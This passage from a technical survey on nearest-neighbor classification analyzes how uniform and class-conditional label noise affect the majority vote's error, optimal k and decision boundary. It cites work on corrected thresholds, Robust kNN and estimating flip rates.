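Suppose ten of the 10,000 reviews are of a product that the manufacturer later recalled, and none of those ten reviewers would buy it again. For a new review of that product, a vote of 100 includes at least 90 reviews of other products. If those are positive, the result of the vote is 1, although η is 0. A vote of nine could include only reviews of the recalled product, and its result would then be correct.

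Measure-smoothness rules this problem out by assumption, since it requires η to change little wherever data are thin. In this example, η goes from 0 to 0.9 across a ball that may contain only 0.1% of the data. With λ = 1/2, ω would have to be at least 28. Because the same ω applies everywhere, the pointwise bound would then be useless for all 10,000 reviews.

In many standard distributions, the density falls toward zero far from the center. Audibert and Tsybakov show that without a positive lower bound on the density, the best possible exponent for β = α = 1 drops from 2/(d + 2) to 2/(d + 3). Gadat, Klein and Marteau (2014), in *Classification with the nearest neighbor rule in general finite dimensional spaces*, analyzed the vote in this setting. Their guarantee for a single k fell short of the best possible rate. They then divided the space into slices, with the density halving from one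 slice to the next, and chose a separate k for each. In the case they worked out fully, this sliced vote reaches the best rate up to logarithmic factors, but it requires knowing the density.

How much sparse regions cost depends on how much of the data they contain. Let γ be an exponent such that the fraction of data where the density is below t is at most a constant times t^γ. Reeve and Kabán (2019), in *Classification with unknown class-conditional label noise on non-compact feature spaces*, give the optimal exponent with correct labels as

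γβ(α+1) / (γ(2β+d) + αβ)

In one dimension with β = α = 1, this is 2/3 in the limit of large γ, which corresponds to a density bounded below. It is 1/2 for exponential tails (γ = 1) and 2/5 for the much heavier Cauchy tails (γ = 1/2).

*Local Nearest Neighbour Classification with Applications to Semi-supervised Learning* (Cannings, Berrett and Samworth, 2017) assumes that η is smoother, with two derivatives near the border between the classes. Changes in η on opposite sides of a point then largely cancel, and the achievable exponent rises to 4/(d + 4), which is 2/3 in two dimensions. The paper gives an example with two coordinates in which the second has exponential tails and η depends only on the first. A vote can reach the rate n^(−2/3) within any bounded region, but over the whole space no single k does better than about n^(−1/2), because when k is large enough for the dense center, the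 neighbors of a point in the tails are too far away.

Their remedy is to make k proportional to the 4/(d + 4) power of the density at x. In two dimensions, a point with one eighth of the density gets one quarter as many voters. This restores the rate of n^(−2/3) in the example. If the density is unknown, Cannings, Berrett and Samworth estimate it from unlabeled examples. Even with a very smooth density in two dimensions, their theorem requires the number of unlabeled examples to grow like n³, which is on the order of a trillion for 10,000 labeled examples.

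Zhao and Lai (2019), in *Minimax Rate Optimal Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Classification and Regression*, choose the number of voters without unlabeled data. They count the training examples within a fixed distance of x, raise this count to the power 4/(d + 4), multiply by a constant, round down and add 1. In two dimensions with a constant of 1, a point with 1,000 examples nearby gets 101 voters and a point with 27 gets 10. The count remains a crude estimate of the density even as n grows, because the distance is fixed. Zhao and Lai still prove that the method reaches the best possible rate under their assumptions, apart from a logarithmic factor in one special case.

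How much a locally chosen k improves the rate depends on the tails and the dimension. With exponential tails in one dimension and α = 1, it raises the exponent for classification from 1/2 to 4/7, and the exponent for estimating η, measured by squared error, from 1/2 to 4/5. But comparing the two classification rates shows that a single k gives a worse rate only when γ is at most 2/d. In twenty dimensions that means γ ≤ 0.1, an extremely heavy tail. So in high dimensions a local k may not improve the worst-case rate, although it can still help at particular points, such as the reviews of the recalled product.

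A small k in sparse regions also makes predictions more sensitive to label noise. If a point has no training examples within the fixed distance, Zhao and Lai's rule sets k = 1 and copies the nearest label, even if it is wrong. Using more neighbors would average out such mistakes, but in a sparse region the extra neighbors are farther away, where the true label may be different.

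## Evenly spread random errors slow learning but leave the boundary in place (2016 to 2020)

A larger vote averages out random label errors, and under uniform noise we can work out how much larger it has to be. The noisy regression function is then η̃(x) = (1 − 2p)η(x) + p. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

η̃(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2p)(η(x) − 1/2)

For every p below one half, the multiplier 1 − 2p is positive, so η̃ is above one half exactly where η is. The disagreement set is therefore empty, and the best predictor of the noisy label is also the best predictor of the true label. Together with Stone's theorem, this makes the vote consistent without any smoothness assumption. At p = 1/2, η̃ is one half everywhere and the labels contain no information. When p is above one half, the vote converges to the opposite of the best prediction.

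The noise brings η̃ closer to one half, so the vote needs more neighbors to be as reliable. For mixed reviews, where η = 0.6, η̃ is 0.54 at p = 0.3 and 0.51 at p = 0.45. With correct labels, a vote of 101 mixed reviews is wrong about 2% of the time. At p = 0.3 the same vote is wrong 21% of the time, and getting back to 2% takes about 630 neighbors. At p = 0.45 it takes about 10,000. The number of neighbors needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2p)², which is 6.25 at p = 0.3 and 100 at p = 0.45.

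### Testing and tuning on noisy labels

Uniform noise also has a simple effect on measured error rates. Suppose a classifier's error rate on true labels is R. It disagrees with a noisy test label if it is right and the label flipped, or if it is wrong and the label did not flip. Its error rate on noisy labels is therefore

R̃ = (1 − R)p + R(1 − p) = p + (1 − 2p)R

Solving for R gives R = (R̃ − p)/(1 − 2p). The vote trained on the uniform review labeler's labels had an error rate of 25.5% on noisy labels. With p = 0.16, the formula recovers its 14% error rate on true labels, since (0.255 − 0.16)/0.68 ≈ 0.14.

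The classifier with the lower error rate on noisy labels also has the lower error rate on true labels. Cannings and colleagues point out that we can therefore choose k by cross-validation on the noisy training data, without modification and without knowing p. But the noise shrinks the difference between error rates, so it takes a larger test set to detect. For example, if two values of k give true error rates of 15% and 16%, their error rates on noisy labels at p = 0.3 are 36% and 36.4%.

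### A bound for finite training sets

Gao and colleagues' bound for the one-neighbor rule kept an error of about p however large the training set was. Their Theorem 2 covers the k-neighbor vote, again for an η that changes by at most L times the distance between two points. It bounds the expected error on true labels by a sum that starts with the Bayes risk. To this it adds a sampling term, which shrinks as k grows, and a distance term, which shrinks as k/n does. Both of these are needed even if every label is correct. The noise contributes one more term:

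2p / ((1 − 2p)√k)

We can see where a term of this form comes from by ignoring distance. If all the neighbors have the same η as the new item and k is odd, the vote's error rate is at most 1 + 2/√k times the lowest possible one. On noisy labels, the lowest possible error rate is p + (1 − 2p)R*, so the vote's excess error is at most (2/√k)(p + (1 − 2p)R*). Dividing by 1 − 2p converts this bound to one on excess risk on true labels, which is 2R*/√k plus the noise term.

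At p = 0.3 the noise term is 1.5/√k, which is 0.15 for 100 neighbors. At p = 0.45 it is 9/√k, which is 0.9 for 100 neighbors and makes the bound useless. Reducing it to 0.15 takes 3,600 neighbors. For any fixed p below one half, the bound converges to the Bayes risk as k goes to infinity and k/n goes to zero.

The bound is often very loose. When a point's true label is certain and all its neighbors share it, a vote of 51 neighbors at p = 0.3 is wrong with probability 0.0014, but the noise term is 0.21. The term also has to cover harder cases, where η is close to one half.

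*Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels* summarizes Gao and colleagues' result as showing that nearest-neighbor voting can learn at similar rates with and without noise. The paper reaches a similar conclusion for its own, less restrictive noise model.

### How much accuracy the noise costs

An upper bound can't tell us how much worse noisy labels are than correct ones, because the actual error may be far below it. Theorem 3 of Cannings and colleagues instead gives the excess risk itself, up to terms that become negligible as the training set grows. For uniform noise in d dimensions, it is

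B₁ / (k(1 − 2p)²) + B₂(k/n)^(4/d)

The first term is called the variance and the second the squared bias. B₁ and B₂ are constants that don't depend on n, k or p. They depend only on the data near the border where η = 1/2, because a large vote makes very few mistakes elsewhere. B₁ is large when a lot of the data lies near the border and η crosses one half slowly. B₂ measures how much the average of η over a small ball centered on the border differs from one half.

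Noise multiplies the variance term by (1 − 2p)^(−2), which is 6.25 at p = 0.3. Near the border, the share of 1s among k neighbors has a chance error of about 1/(2√k), with or without noise. But η̃ changes only 1 − 2p times as fast as η, so this is equivalent to an error of about 1/(2√k(1 − 2p)) in η. At p = 0.3, the band of η values where the vote is unreliable is therefore 2.5 times as wide. A mistake in this band also adds 2.5 times as much excess error on average, because the wider band reaches points where η is farther from one half. Multiplying these two factors gives 6.25.

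Uniform noise doesn't change the leading bias term. Suppose η(x) = 0.51, but the neighbors extend into a region where 0 is more common, so their average η is 0.48. With correct labels, the vote tends to be 0, which is wrong. At p = 0.3, the neighbors' average η̃ is 0.492, still below one half, so the vote still tends to be 0. The average crosses one half at the same points whatever p is, so uniform noise doesn't move the boundary that a vote over very many neighbors would produce.

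The theorem needs much stronger assumptions than consistency does:

- There are at least five dimensions.
- The inputs have a continuous density that is positive everywhere. It has two well-behaved derivatives near the border, and so does η.
- The slope of η is bounded away from zero along the border, and η is bounded away from one half outside a neighborhood of it.
- The data have finite moments of some order above 4d/(d − 4), and a related condition limits how much of the border lies in sparse regions.
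- Both k and n/k grow at least as fast as some small power of n.

The moment condition rules out heavy tails by requiring finite moments of order above 20 in five dimensions and above 5 in twenty dimensions. Normal clouds meet it because all their moments are finite. The three review clusters don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions because η is never exactly one half there, so there is no border to analyze. Data on a thin sheet inside a larger space don't satisfy them either, because they have no density in that space.

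The theorem also restricts the flip rates. Reeve and Kabán describe the restriction as requiring the noise to become symmetric between the classes as η approaches one half. Uniform noise always meets it. (The full theorem also allows some noise that varies with the example, including kinds that make the vote more accurate.)

In four dimensions or fewer, the variance term is the same, but the theorem gives only an upper limit on the rest of the excess risk. The formula for B₂ contains the density along the border raised to the power 1 − 4/d. Below four dimensions this power is negative, so sparse stretches of the border can make B₂ very large or infinite.

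### The best k and the effect of dimension

Noise increases the variance but not the bias, so the best response is to use more neighbors. Minimizing the sum of the two terms over k shows that the best k grows by a factor of

(1 − 2p)^(−2d/(d+4))

With k increased by this factor, the variance and the bias both end up larger than with correct labels, and by the same proportion. Corollary 4 of Cannings and colleagues states the result: as long as B₂ is positive, the ratio of the excess risk with noisy labels to the excess risk with correct labels tends to

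(1 − 2p)^(−8/(d+4))

For a flip rate of p = 0.3 in d = 5 dimensions, the best k grows by a factor of 6.25^(5/9) = 2.77 and the excess risk by a factor of 6.25^(4/9) = 2.26. The table gives the factors for other flip rates and for twenty dimensions.

| Flip rate p | Variance at the same k | Best k, d = 5 | Excess risk, d = 5 | Best k, d = 20 | Excess risk, d = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
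| 0.10 | 1.56 | 1.28 | 1.22 | 1.45 | 1.08 |
| 0.16 | 2.16 | 1.53 | 1.41 | 1.90 | 1.14 |
| 0.30 | 6.25 | 2.77 | 2.26 | 4.61 | 1.36 |
| 0.45 | 100 | 12.9 | 7.74 | 46.4 | 2.15 |

These factors multiply the excess risk, not the whole error rate. If the Bayes risk is 14% and a vote with correct labels has an error rate of 15%, a factor of 2.26 raises the error rate to about 16.3%.

It may seem odd that noise costs less in twenty dimensions than in five. At the best k, the excess risk is proportional to

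(n(1 − 2p)²)^(−4/(d+4))

so n noisy labels are worth about as much as n(1 − 2p)² correct ones. At p = 0.3, 10,000 noisy labels are worth 1,600 correct ones. At p = 0.16 they are worth about 4,600. The exchange rate is the same in every dimension, but in high dimensions extra data barely helps, so losing 84% of it does little harm.

Ignoring constants, 10,000 correct labels in five dimensions give an excess risk of 10,000^(−4/9) = 0.017, and 1,600 give 0.038. In twenty dimensions the figures are 0.215 and 0.292. The noise multiplies the excess risk by a smaller factor in twenty dimensions, but it adds a larger amount to a risk that is already much higher. The constants also depend on the dimension, so these numbers only illustrate the pattern. In either case, making up for the noise completely takes 6.25 times as many labels.

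Cannings and colleagues checked the ratio in five-dimensional simulations, choosing k by cross-validation on the noisy data. For uniform noise with p = 0.1, the theory predicts a ratio of 1.22. They report good agreement overall, with slight discrepancies in two of the five settings, including uniform noise. They give three possible reasons for the discrepancies: k may have been too small for the theory to be accurate, the chosen values of k did not exactly follow the formula, and a ratio of two small excess risks is hard to estimate precisely.

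### A method that stays wrong

Not every classifier is consistent under uniform noise. Linear discriminant analysis models each class as a normal distribution, with the same spread for both classes. It estimates the two centers, the common spread and the share of each class from the labeled data, then computes the straight boundary that would be best if those estimates were correct.

Cannings and colleagues tested this method in their simulation with class shares of 90% and 10% and a Bayes risk of 7.0%. The data there really do come from two normal distributions with the same spread, and the method did especially well with correct labels. With 30% of the labels flipped, its error stayed above the Bayes risk even with large training sets, unlike the neighbor vote's. A support vector machine, which can also draw curved borders, behaved much like the neighbor vote.

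The flipped labels distort the estimates. Of all the examples, 7% are true 1s that kept their label and 27% are true 0s that flipped. The group labeled 1 therefore makes up 34% of the data instead of 10%, and about four fifths of it belongs to class 0. The true centers of classes 0 and 1 are at −1 and 1 on the horizontal axis, but the groups labeled 0 and 1 have average positions of −0.91 and −0.59. Each group is now a mixture of two normal clouds, so the formula, which assumes one cloud per group, no longer gives the right border.

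Theorem 6 of Cannings and colleagues gives the boundary that linear discriminant analysis approaches with unlimited data. This boundary is parallel to the correct one but usually in the wrong place. In this simulation, the Bayes classifier predicts class 1 to the right of 1.10 on the horizontal axis, while linear discriminant analysis eventually does so only to the right of 2.02. It therefore misses 84% of class 1, compared with 54% for the Bayes classifier. Its error rate approaches 8.6%, and more data with the same noise would not lower that limit.

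The method is consistent under uniform noise if the two classes are equally common, as Lachenbruch found in 1966. Otherwise, for each flip rate and pair of class shares, exactly one separation between the classes puts the boundary in the right place. The neighbor vote does not require a particular separation, because it makes no assumption about the shape of the classes and only has to determine which label is more common near x.

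### Why earlier studies found the vote fragile

Neighbor methods nevertheless had a reputation for being sensitive to noise. Wilson and Martinez (2000), in *An Integrated Instance-Based Learning Algorithm*, list this as a shortcoming of the basic nearest-neighbor rule, which copies the label of the single nearest example.

The small-k analysis that Cannings and colleagues attribute to "Okamoto and Nobuhiro" is by Okamoto and Yugami (1997), in *An Average-Case Analysis of the K-Nearest Neighbar Classifier for Noisy Domains*. (Nobuhiro is Yugami's first name.)

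Noise increases the excess risk more when k is too small, and the formula of Cannings and colleagues gives the size of the increase. Suppose we choose the best k for correct labels in five dimensions and keep it when 30% of the labels are wrong. With correct labels, variance is 4/9 of the excess risk at that k. The noise multiplies the variance by 6.25 and leaves the rest unchanged, so the excess risk becomes 3.33 times as large, compared with 2.26 times if we had increased k. If k was already far too small, nearly all of the excess risk was variance, so the noise multiplies the excess risk by almost 6.25.

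A small dataset may have no good k to switch to. With 100 training examples, a vote among 51 neighbors uses more than half of the data.

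## Unequal error rates between classes move the boundary (2016 to 2019)

Under uniform noise, if most true labels in a neighborhood are 1, most noisy labels there are always 1 too. This can fail when the labeler records true 1s as 0 more often than true 0s as 1, as happened with the mixed reviews under the class-conditional labeler (p0 = 0.04, p1 = 0.28).

### How far the boundary moves

The majority of the noisy labels is 1 where η̃ is above one half. With class-conditional noise, this means

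(1 − p0 − p1)η(x) + p0 > 1/2

Subtracting p0 and dividing by 1 − p0 − p1, which is positive by assumption, gives

η(x) > (1/2 − p0) / (1 − p0 − p1)

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) derived this boundary in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. For the review labeler it is 0.46/0.68 = 0.676. The disagreement set consists of the points with η between one half and the new boundary, an interval of width |p1 − p0| / (2(1 − p0 − p1)).

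| p0 | p1 | A large vote answers 1 when η is above | Values of η in the disagreement set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.500 | none |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.571 | 0.5 to 0.571 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.667 | 0.5 to 0.667 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.667 | 0.5 to 0.667 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.333 | 0.333 to 0.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.333 (never) | everything above 0.5 |

Error rates of 0.30 and 0.40 move the boundary as far as rates of 0.10 and 0.30, although they differ by half as much. Higher overall noise brings η̃ closer to one half, so a smaller difference between the rates is enough to move it to the other side.

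### An upper bound on the loss

Theorem 1 of Gao and colleagues bounds the vote's expected error on true labels. Let A(Δ) be the set of points where η̃ is not at least Δ away from one half on the correct side, leaving out points where η is exactly one half. Under the same smoothness assumption as their other bounds, with constant L in d dimensions, the error is at most

R* + μ(A(Δ)) + 1/√k + 2((1 − p0 − p1)L/√d)^(d/(d+1)) · (k/n)^(1/(d+1))

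Here μ(A(Δ)) is the fraction of the data in A(Δ), and Δ is the larger of √(log k / k) and a distance term that shrinks as k/n does. Outside A(Δ), if the neighbors are close enough, the vote is on the wrong side with probability at most exp(−kΔ²/2). This is at most 1/√k because Δ is at least √(log k / k). Inside A(Δ), the proof counts every prediction as an error.

As k goes to infinity and k/n goes to zero, Δ goes to zero and A(Δ) shrinks to the disagreement set. The limiting excess risk is therefore at most the fraction of the data in that set. (If η̃ is exactly one half on a positive fraction of the data where η is not, the bound has to include those points too.)

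For the reviews, the disagreement set is the mixed cluster, which is 20% of the data, so the bound allows an error rate of up to 34%. The actual limit is 18%, because a wrong prediction on a mixed review adds only |2η − 1| = 0.2 to the chance of error.

The bound can be uninformative for finite samples. With p0 = 0.1, p1 = 0.3, L = 1, two dimensions, 10,000 examples and k = 100, Δ is 0.49. Since η̃ always lies between 0.1 and 0.7, it is never that far from one half, and the theorem counts practically all predictions as errors.

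Gao and colleagues conclude that the vote classifies most data correctly "except for a handful of examples". But the theorem doesn't limit the size of the disagreement set, which depends on how much of the data has η between one half and the shifted boundary.

They also simulated the problem with inputs spread evenly over the unit square and η(x₁, x₂) = (1 − sin(2πx₁)sin(2πx₂))/2, which gives a Bayes risk of about 29.7%. They trained on 8,000 examples, tested on 7,000 with correct labels, and averaged the results over 20 random draws of the noise. With unequal flip rates, the vote's error did not approach the Bayes risk as k increased.

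### Why another consistent method would not help

An upper bound does not show whether the vote loses accuracy, or whether a different method trained on the same labels could avoid the loss. Theorem 5.1 of Reeve and Kabán answers both questions by showing that any method that is consistent for predicting the noisy labels is inconsistent for the true labels if the disagreement set contains a positive fraction of the data.

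To prove it, take the points where η and η̃ lie on opposite sides of one half, each at least θ away from it. Whichever answer a classifier gives at such a point, it is the less probable label of one of the two kinds, true or noisy. That adds at least 2θ to the chance of error on labels of that kind. So for any classifier,

excess risk on true labels + excess risk on noisy labels ≥ 2θ × (fraction of data at such points)

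If the second term on the left goes to zero with more data, the first cannot. (Reeve and Kabán have θ instead of 2θ because their formula for excess risk integrates |η − 1/2| rather than |2η − 1|. The conclusion is the same.)

For mixed reviews, η is 0.6 and η̃ is 0.448, so θ is 0.052 and the two excess risks must add up to at least 0.0208. Answering 0 on these reviews gives an excess risk of 0.04 on the true labels and zero on the noisy ones, while answering 1 gives zero on the true labels and 0.0208 on the noisy ones.

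This seems to contradict earlier claims that neighbor votes and other flexible methods are robust to label noise. Reeve and Kabán found that those claims assume, sometimes implicitly, either uniform noise or an η bounded away from 1/2. Cannings and colleagues also avoid the problem in their convergence rates by restricting the flip rates near η = 1/2.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, state that consistency on the noisy labels implies consistency on the true ones when the flip rate is the same for both classes at each x and always below one half. They call this noise "instance-dependent" because the flip rate may vary with x, but the term makes the claim sound more general than it is. Under these conditions the disagreement set is empty, so Theorem 5.1 doesn't apply.

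Keeping η away from one half also helps only if the gap is wide enough. In the review example, η always differs from one half by at least 0.1, but the labeler moves the boundary by 0.176, and the mixed reviews fall between the old boundary and the new one.

### A worked example

Reeve and Kabán construct a family of examples in which the plain vote is inconsistent. With p0 = 0.1 and p1 = 0.3, the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and η has three pieces:

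- From x = 0 to 7/18, η(x) = 3x/2, which rises from 0 to 7/12.
- From x = 7/18 to 13/18, η is constant at 7/12, about 0.583.
- From x = 13/18 to 1, η(x) = (3x − 1)/2, which rises from 7/12 to 1.

On the plateau, η̃ = 0.6 × 7/12 + 0.1 = 0.45, so the noisy label is more likely to be 0 even though the true label is more likely to be 1.

The boundary for these flip rates is 2/3, so the disagreement set contains every point with η between 1/2 and 2/3. Since η reaches 1/2 at x = 1/3 and 2/3 at x = 7/9, the set has mass 7/9 − 1/3 = 4/9. The paper counts only the plateau, which has mass 1/3. That is enough for its theorem, but it omits a stretch of mass 1/18 on each side of the plateau.

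The Bayes risk is the average of min(η, 1 − η) over the inputs. The two rising pieces together cover every value of η from 0 to 1, and because their slope is 3/2, each unit of η corresponds to 2/3 of a unit of x. They contribute 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6. The plateau contributes 1/3 × 5/12 = 5/36. The total is 11/36, or about 0.306.

The limiting excess risk of the plain vote is the integral of |2η − 1| over the disagreement set:

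- The plateau contributes 1/3 × (2 × 7/12 − 1) = 1/18, about 0.056.
- The two short stretches contribute 2/3 times the integral of 2η − 1 from η = 1/2 to 2/3. The integral is (1/6)² = 1/36, so this comes to 1/54, about 0.019.

The total is 2/27, or about 0.074, and the vote's error rate approaches 0.380. Theorem 1 of Gao and colleagues allows up to 0.306 + 0.444 = 0.75.

On the plateau, using more neighbors makes the vote worse. A single neighbor gives the better answer, 1, 45% of the time. A vote of 101 neighbors from the plateau gives that answer about 16% of the time, and a vote of 1,001 less than 0.1% of the time.

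### Changing the threshold when the rates are known

Class-conditional noise moves the boundary, but ranking points by the noisy regression function η̃ gives the same order as ranking them by η, because η̃ is an increasing function of η. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) points out that an optimal score can be learned directly from such labels, and that the only difficulty is where to put the cutoff.

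If we know the flip rates, we can calculate the cutoff by putting η = 1/2 into the formula for η̃:

(1 − p0 − p1)/2 + p0 = (1 + p0 − p1)/2

The corrected vote predicts 1 when the share of 1s among the neighbors is at least this value. In the worked example the threshold is 0.4, below the plateau's 0.45, so the corrected vote approaches the Bayes risk of 0.306. For the review labeler the threshold is 0.38, and the mixed reviews, at 0.448, are correctly above it. With 101 mixed reviews voting, the plain vote gives the worse answer about 85% of the time and the corrected vote about 9% of the time.

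With correct labels, the same vote of 101 fails only about 2% of the time. The correction puts the boundary back but doesn't remove the squeeze:

η̃(x) − (1 + p0 − p1)/2 = (1 − p0 − p1)(η(x) − 1/2)

This is the equation for uniform noise with 1 − p0 − p1 in place of 1 − 2p. The number of neighbors needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − p0 − p1)². For rates of 0.1 and 0.3, this factor is 2.8, the same as for uniform noise at 0.2. If the margin condition holds for η around one half with exponent α, it also holds for η̃ around the corrected threshold with the same α and a larger constant.

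Gao and colleagues apply the correction after the ordinary majority vote in their method, Robust kNN. If p1 is larger than p0, the method changes a 0 to a 1 whenever the share of 1s is between (1 + p0 − p1)/2 and one half. If p0 is larger, it changes a 1 to a 0 whenever the share is between one half and (1 + p0 − p1)/2. Except at exact ties, this gives the same result as comparing the share with the corrected threshold directly. They prove that with known rates the method is consistent if k goes to infinity and k/n goes to zero. With a fixed k, the excess risk in the limit is of order 1/√k.

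Natarajan and colleagues had reached the same number by assigning different losses to the two kinds of error. Let α be (1 + p0 − p1)/2. The loss is 1 − α for answering 0 when the noisy label is 1, and α for answering 1 when the noisy label is 0. At a point x, answering 1 then has the lower expected loss exactly when η̃(x) is above α. In a neighbor vote, this means giving each recorded 1 a weight of 1 − α and each recorded 0 a weight of α. For the review labeler the weights are 0.62 and 0.38, so a recorded 0 counts for less, because it is more likely to be a mistake.

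They also prove that, for every classifier, the average cost on noisy labels equals (1 − p0 − p1)/2 times the error rate on true labels, plus a constant that is the same for all classifiers. This gives a way to choose k or compare classifiers without any correct labels, which the ordinary error rate on noisy labels no longer does. Compare two classifiers for the reviews that differ only on the mixed cluster:

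| Answer on mixed reviews | Error on true labels | Error on noisy labels | Weighted cost on noisy labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14% | 27.9% | 0.113 |
| 0 | 18% | 25.8% | 0.127 |

The ordinary noisy error rate is lower for the worse classifier. The weighted cost ranks the two correctly, with a difference of 0.0136, which is 0.34 times the true difference of 0.04. So although cross-validation on noisy labels is safe under uniform noise, here it can select the wrong classifier unless it uses the weights.

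A similar correction is needed when the two kinds of error have different costs, even if the noise is uniform. Suppose missing a repeat buyer costs four times as much as a false alarm. The best rule then predicts 1 wherever η is above 0.2, so the cutoff for the vote share is (1 − p0 − p1) × 0.2 + p0, which is 0.38 under uniform noise with p = 0.3. Menon and colleagues show that when the flip rate varies with x but is equal for both classes, one half is the only cutoff that the noise doesn't move. Correcting any other cutoff requires knowing the flip rate at each point.

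### When every input has a certain answer

If each input determines its true label, η is either 0 or 1. Class-conditional noise changes these values to p0 and 1 − p1. When p0 and p1 are both below one half, 1 − p1 is above one half, so the disagreement set is empty. The plain vote is then consistent however unequal the rates are. For example, with p0 = 0.1 and p1 = 0.4, the share of 1s approaches 0.1 around true 0s and 0.6 around true 1s.

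The plain vote fails when one class's error rate exceeds one half. With p0 = 0.1 and p1 = 0.6, the rates still add up to less than 1, but only 40% of the labels around true 1s are 1s. A vote over many neighbors therefore returns 0 everywhere and misses every positive. If 30% of the items are positive, the vote is 70% accurate, which is worse than the 75% accuracy of the labels it uses.

The corrected threshold is (1 + 0.1 − 0.6)/2 = 0.25, halfway between 0.1 and 0.4. With 101 neighbors that share the new item's true label, the corrected vote misses about one positive in a thousand, and false alarms are even rarer. Its accuracy approaches 100% as the data and the number of neighbors grow. When the answers are certain, the same is true for any threshold strictly between p0 and 1 − p1, so the flip rates don't have to be known precisely.

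Such high rates occur in positive-unlabeled learning, where some positives have labels and everything else is unlabeled. Reeve and Kabán note that we can treat the unlabeled items as negatives contaminated with positives. Then p0 is 0, and p1 is the share of positives without a label, which can easily exceed one half.

### Robust kNN on benchmark data

Gao and colleagues tested Robust kNN on twenty standard datasets with between 270 and 78,823 examples. When a dataset had more than two classes, they randomly divided the classes into two groups to make a two-class problem. They flipped the training labels at three pairs of rates: 10% for one class and 20% for the other, 30% and 10%, and 40% for both. They averaged each accuracy over 40 runs.

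At unequal error rates, Robust kNN was significantly more accurate than the plain vote in 19 of 40 comparisons and never significantly less accurate. Thirteen of the 19 wins came at rates of 30% and 10%, which move the boundary by 0.167, and the other six came at rates of 10% and 20%, which move it by 0.071. At equal rates, which don't move the boundary, Robust kNN won four comparisons, lost four and tied twelve.

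At error rates of 30% and 10%, Robust kNN improved accuracy by less than two percentage points on most datasets. The largest gain was on a dataset called splice, where accuracy rose from 64.9% to 77.2%. On pendigits, a set of handwritten digits, the plain vote was 98.9% accurate and Robust kNN reached 99.1%. The plain vote's high accuracy on pendigits fits the analysis of certain answers, since both error rates were below one half and few inputs in such a dataset are ambiguous.

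Robust kNN also did well against six other methods for noisy labels. One was a support vector machine with the weighted loss of Natarajan and colleagues. Robust kNN beat it in 28 comparisons, tied in 25 and lost in seven. The threshold correction can't explain all of this advantage. On the letter dataset, with error rates of 10% and 20%, the support vector machine was 76.5% accurate, the plain vote 92.8% and Robust kNN 92.9%.

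Four of the six competing methods, including that support vector machine, were given the true flip rates, while Robust kNN had to estimate them from the noisy labels. Its estimates were often poor. On pendigits, it estimated both rates at 8.4% when they were actually 40%. But the threshold depends only on the difference between the rates, which it correctly estimated as zero. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) shows that noisy labels alone do not determine the Bayes classifier in most problems, so estimating the rates reliably requires further assumptions.

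## Estimating unknown error rates from the noisy labels (2013 to 2021)

To use the corrected threshold, (1 + p0 − p1)/2, we need to know the difference between the flip rates. Usually the only data we have are the noisy labels.

### Several explanations for the same labels

Suppose the class-conditional labeler has labeled so many reviews that we know η̃ exactly. It is 0.652 for praise, 0.448 for mixed reviews and 0.074 for complaints. Each row of the table describes a labeler and a task that would together produce these values.

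| p0 | p1 | η, praise | η, mixed | η, complaints | Best answer for mixed reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.652 | 0.448 | 0.074 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.074 | 0.348 | 1 | 0.647 | 0 | 1 |

The true error rates in this example are 0.04 and 0.28, but the labels are equally consistent with a perfect labeler on a more uncertain task.

Any candidate rates p0 and p1 imply the regression function η = (η̃ − p0)/(1 − p0 − p1). Its values are valid probabilities as long as p0 is at most the smallest value of η̃ and p1 is at most one minus the largest. So p0 can be anything from 0 to 0.074, and p1 anything from 0 to 0.348, which puts the corrected threshold between 0.326 and 0.537. Since η̃ is above that whole interval for praise and below it for complaints, the labels determine the answer for those reviews, which are 80% of the total, but not for the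 mixed ones.

Swapping the two classes gives another explanation. A labeler with p0 = 0.72 and p1 = 0.96, on a task where η is 0.1, 0.4 and 0.95, would produce the same noisy labels. The usual assumption that p0 + p1 < 1 rules this out.

### The range assumption

Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) studied the problem in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* because of an application in nuclear safeguards. Neutron detectors also respond to gamma rays, and fission produces both. Close to half of the pulses recorded as neutrons may therefore come from gamma rays, and the exact share is unknown.

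Their solution uses mutual irreducibility, a condition from a shorter 2013 paper by Clayton Scott and colleagues. It requires that neither class contain a group of examples distributed exactly like the other class. If η were at least 0.05 for every review, and the classes were equally common, the condition would fail because about 5% of the true 1s would have texts distributed exactly like those of the true 0s. From the noisy labels alone, we could not distinguish these reviews from true 0s that the labeler had recorded as 1.

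Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, worked with an equivalent condition on η, which Reeve and Kabán call the range assumption. It says that η gets arbitrarily close to 0 somewhere in the data and arbitrarily close to 1 somewhere else. Where η is 0, every recorded 1 is an error, so η̃ equals p0. Where η is 1, every recorded 0 is an error, so η̃ equals 1 − p1. Since η̃ increases with η, these are its extremes:

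min η̃ = p0 and max η̃ = 1 − p1

If η approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them, the same holds for the limits of η̃. Two normally distributed classes with different means and the same covariance satisfy the assumption, because η tends to 0 in one direction and to 1 in the other.

Of all the rates that fit the noisy labels, the range assumption selects the largest p0 and the largest p1. It attributes as much uncertainty as possible to the labeler and as little as possible to the task. Blanchard and colleagues call this maximal denoising, and they prove that any procedure with four properties must arrive at it:

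- It gives an answer for every pair of distinct noisy distributions.
- It treats the two classes alike.
- Its estimated noise levels don't jump when the real ones change slightly.
- If it ever identifies a pair of distributions as the clean ones, it recovers the same pair after a little mixing between them.

This argument supports a default, which can be wrong for a given task. For example, someone who knows that both classes are normally distributed doesn't need a procedure that works for every distribution and may correctly estimate lower error rates.

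### Estimating the rates from the extremes

The method that Reeve and Kabán analyze is the version of Robust kNN for unknown rates. It has three steps:

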